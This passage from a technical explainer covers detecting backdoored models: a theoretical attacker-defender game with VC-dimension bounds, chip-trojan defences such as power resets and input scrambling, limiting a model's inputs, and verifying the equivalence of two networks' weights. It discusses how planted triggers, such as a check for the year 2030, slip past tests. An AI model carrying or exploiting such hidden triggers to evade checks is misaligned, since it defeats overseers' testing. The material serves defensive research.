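3. The attacker chooses a candidate h from the class that differs from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or h with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

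The defender can read the code of the model they receive and run it on further inputs from D, but has no copy of f to compare it with. They don't have to search for the trigger, because they only judge the input they are given.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger is known. Suppose each model in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger, they could put f's 1 there and h's at a random place. Whether given f or h, the defender would then see a model with its 1 at a random place and an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so they could only guess which one they had.

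Whether defence is possible depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For example, models that output 1 when a number x is at least some threshold a, and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. They can produce both 0 and 1 on a single input, but on two inputs they can't output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. The signs of the sine waves sin(ωx) have an infinite VC dimension because they can match any pattern on any number of suitably placed tests. A class of 2^B models has a VC dimension of at most B because it can't produce more patterns than it has models.

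Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant factor) · VC · ε,

or 1/2 if that is larger. The constant factor stays between fixed limits. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender wins by predicting what the output should be. They run the model they received on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and use a learning algorithm to predict its output on the input in question. If the model is h, the chance that the samples include an input where h and f differ is at most about one in five, so the prediction usually reflects f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the model's actual output. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 samples, and the defender provably has at least a 98.5% chance of winning if they make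 enough predictions.

Random tests are more likely to find a common trigger, but this defence works better when the trigger is rare, because the defender can learn from more samples before meeting an input on which h and f differ.

The defence fails when ε is too large for the class. Suppose the class can produce every pattern on some set of 1,000 inputs, D is uniform over that set, and f has a random pattern on it. Changing f's output at the trigger gives an h that differs on one input in 1,000. The pattern of h is also completely random, so the defender learns nothing about the change from the code or the other outputs.

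A defender with limited computing time is in a weaker position, because the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. If some fast algorithm can learn every model in the class from random examples, the same voting method gives a fast defence. But for logic circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of input bits, n, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing. Their proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that any two programs with identical behaviour can be scrambled so that no fast algorithm can tell which is which. The trigger in this proof affects only one input in 2^n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

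If the models are decision trees and D is uniform, the defender can work fast without learning, by counting questions. Each branch point in a decision tree is a yes-or-no question about the input, and the answers lead to a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−60). If the number of questions before the trigger reaches a leaf is a in f and b in h, then f and h differ on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. That is at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. A random input takes 30 or more questions in f with probability at most 1,000 · 2^(−30), or about one in a million. The trigger therefore almost always takes more than 30 questions in h, and the defender can reject any input that does.

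The numbers are much less favourable for a language model. With a billion 16-bit parameters, its VC dimension could be as high as 16 billion. At that size, the calculation that gave 98.5% would apply only if the trigger affected fewer than one prompt in 16 trillion. Each vote would take about 3 trillion runs of the model, or a century at a thousand runs a second, and the defender would need many votes for every prompt.

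The assumption that the trigger is random is also unlikely to hold. It could fit an accidental fault, but somebody who plants a trigger can choose it to suit their purpose. For example, a trigger that checks whether the year is 2030 isn't a random draw from the prompts of 2026, and it affects every prompt once 2030 arrives.

### Controlling what the model can read

A model can't respond to information it never receives. If an operator removes a field from the input, or gives it the same value in every test and real use, h can't use changes in that field as a trigger. If the field must vary but has few possible values, such as a date within a single century, the tester can try them all. These methods rely on limits on the inputs rather than on the permitted models, so they work for any h, however complicated.

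Hardware engineers use this approach against triggers based on time. A modern chip combines blocks of circuitry from many suppliers, and Trippel, Shin and colleagues note in *Bomberman* that nobody has the computing power to check a design exhaustively for malicious changes. One block could count clock cycles and misbehave at a certain count. A 40-bit counter in a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second takes about 18 minutes to run through all its values. Engineers test designs in much slower simulations, and a typical test might cover ten million cycles, which is a hundredth of a second of real use.

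Hardware security researchers Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed cutting the power to each untrusted block before it has run for longer than it ran in testing. The block loses everything it has stored, so its counter starts again. If no time-based trigger went off during the tests, none can go off in use, because the block never runs past the tested time. In this example, the chip would have to reset the block at least a hundred times a second.

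Some blocks need to keep data from one period to the next. The chip copies that data to a trusted place before each reset and restores it afterwards. A malicious block might hide its count in the copied data, but it would then have to produce incorrect data during testing too, where an engineer could notice. The defence fails if the block has memory that survives without power.

Another method defends against triggers that are particular data values. If a block only stores data, the chip can scramble each value with a random number on the way in and unscramble it on the way out, so an attacker can't predict which values the block will receive. If a block squares numbers, the chip can first multiply the input by a random number. To square 12, it might multiply by 7, send 84 to the block, and divide the result, 7,056, by 49 to get 144. Self-correction uses the same idea, and both methods depend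 on the structure of the task.

An operator can restrict a language model in a similar way if its task is narrow enough. Suppose a bank uses one to sort payments, and software builds each prompt from five fields with ten permitted values each. There are only 100,000 possible prompts, so a tester running a thousand a second can try them all in under two minutes. If two models have no memory between prompts and each always gives the same output for the same prompt, agreement on all 100,000 guarantees that they will agree on every prompt the software can build. When there are too many prompts to run, combinatorial testing can still cover every combination of values within each small group of fields.

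This approach fails when the input includes free text. If the bank adds a comment box of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10^100 possible comments. Fixing the date field also no longer keeps the date out of the input, because a comment can mention an election result, a new phone or the age of someone whose date of birth is known. In the chip, the block could measure time only by keeping its own count, which a reset erases. Starting a new conversation also erases what a language model has read, but the next user's text can reveal the date again.

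Scrambling the text would not work, because the model needs its meaning to do the job. If a customer asks about a tax rule that came into force in 2030, no rewording can hide the year and still allow a correct answer. The operator could have another model turn each comment into a form with a few fixed fields, and show h only the form. The tester could then check h completely, but the model that reads the comments would need its own guarantee.

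### Comparing the weights

A white-box tester can compare the weights of f and h directly. Suppose each model is a single linear layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix, W for f and W′ for h. Their outputs differ by (W′ − W)x. If W′ − W has a spectral norm of at most 0.01 and every input has a Euclidean norm of at most 10, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1 on every input. If the outputs are logits, h gives the same answer as f whenever f's answer leads by more than 0.2. This bound requires no tests, and it rules out any trigger that would have to change the outputs by more than 0.1.

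With more layers, the bound grows. Suppose both models have D layers with ReLU between them and no added constants. Each matrix has a norm of at most s, corresponding matrices differ by at most η, and inputs have length at most R. The tester can turn f into h by replacing one layer at a time. Each replacement changes the output by at most η · s^(D−1) · R, because the other D − 1 layers can each stretch the input or the change by a factor of s. Adding up all D replacements gives

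|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ D · η · s^(D−1) · R.

For D = 50, η = 0.01, R = 10 and s = 1, the models can differ by at most 5. For s = 2, the bound is about 3 × 10^15, which is too large to be useful, as is the product of layer norms. Attention and normalisation layers can raise the bound further.

Even so, comparing weights can reveal changes that tests miss, such as the swapped embedding for "insulin". Two models with identical weights, run by identical code, behave the same on every input. But a large difference in weights doesn't show that two models behave differently. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices without changing any output. A model retrained from a new random start could also behave much like f while having very different weights.

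Verification programs follow a whole region of inputs through the network to get tighter bounds. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a test checks one input, whereas verification proves a property for every input in a region or looks for a counterexample. Most research has been on local robustness, which means that one classifier gives the same answer for all inputs close to a given one.

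Bounding f and h separately and then subtracting works badly for equivalence. If all the program knows is that a unit's output lies between 0 and 1 in each model, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, even if the models are identical. Differential verification follows the difference itself. If x is a layer's input in f and x′ is its input in h, the outputs differ by

W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x.

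The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. Both models receive the same prompt, so the difference starts at zero.

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two programs from 2020, use this approach. In 2025 Samuel Teuber and colleagues combined it with zonotopes, which describe a set of possible values by expressing each quantity in terms of shared unknowns. If x is between 0 and 1, a zonotope writes it as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Subtracting x from itself then gives zero, whereas subtracting the range 0 to 1 from itself gives −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the method with two copies of a small network that has two inputs between 0 and 1. The difference between the copies is zero at every layer, which proves that they are equivalent for all inputs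 in this range.

ReLU units make the problem harder when the weights differ. If a unit could be on for some inputs in the region and off for others, the program has to approximate it or treat the two cases separately. A hundred such units produce up to 2^100 combinations. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses branch and bound, a standard technique that splits the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose.

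Language models add another difficulty because their token embeddings are isolated points. A verifier could prove that f and h agree on all vectors close to one prompt's embeddings, but that region usually contains no other prompt. A region large enough to include other wordings also includes a vast number of vectors that no text produces, and the proof would have to cover them all.

Some verification methods are designed for large language models, but they check whether two programs carry out the same calculation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of one model written in different software frameworks. It also describes TrainVerify, which checks that training spread over many processors is equivalent to the original calculation and uses smaller versions of the model's arrays to handle the largest models. Another tool, TTrace, compares intermediate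 results with those of a trusted version, but this gives only experimental evidence. Proofs of equivalence can show that moving a model to new software has left its calculations unchanged, apart from rounding, but they don't limit how much retraining can change its behaviour.
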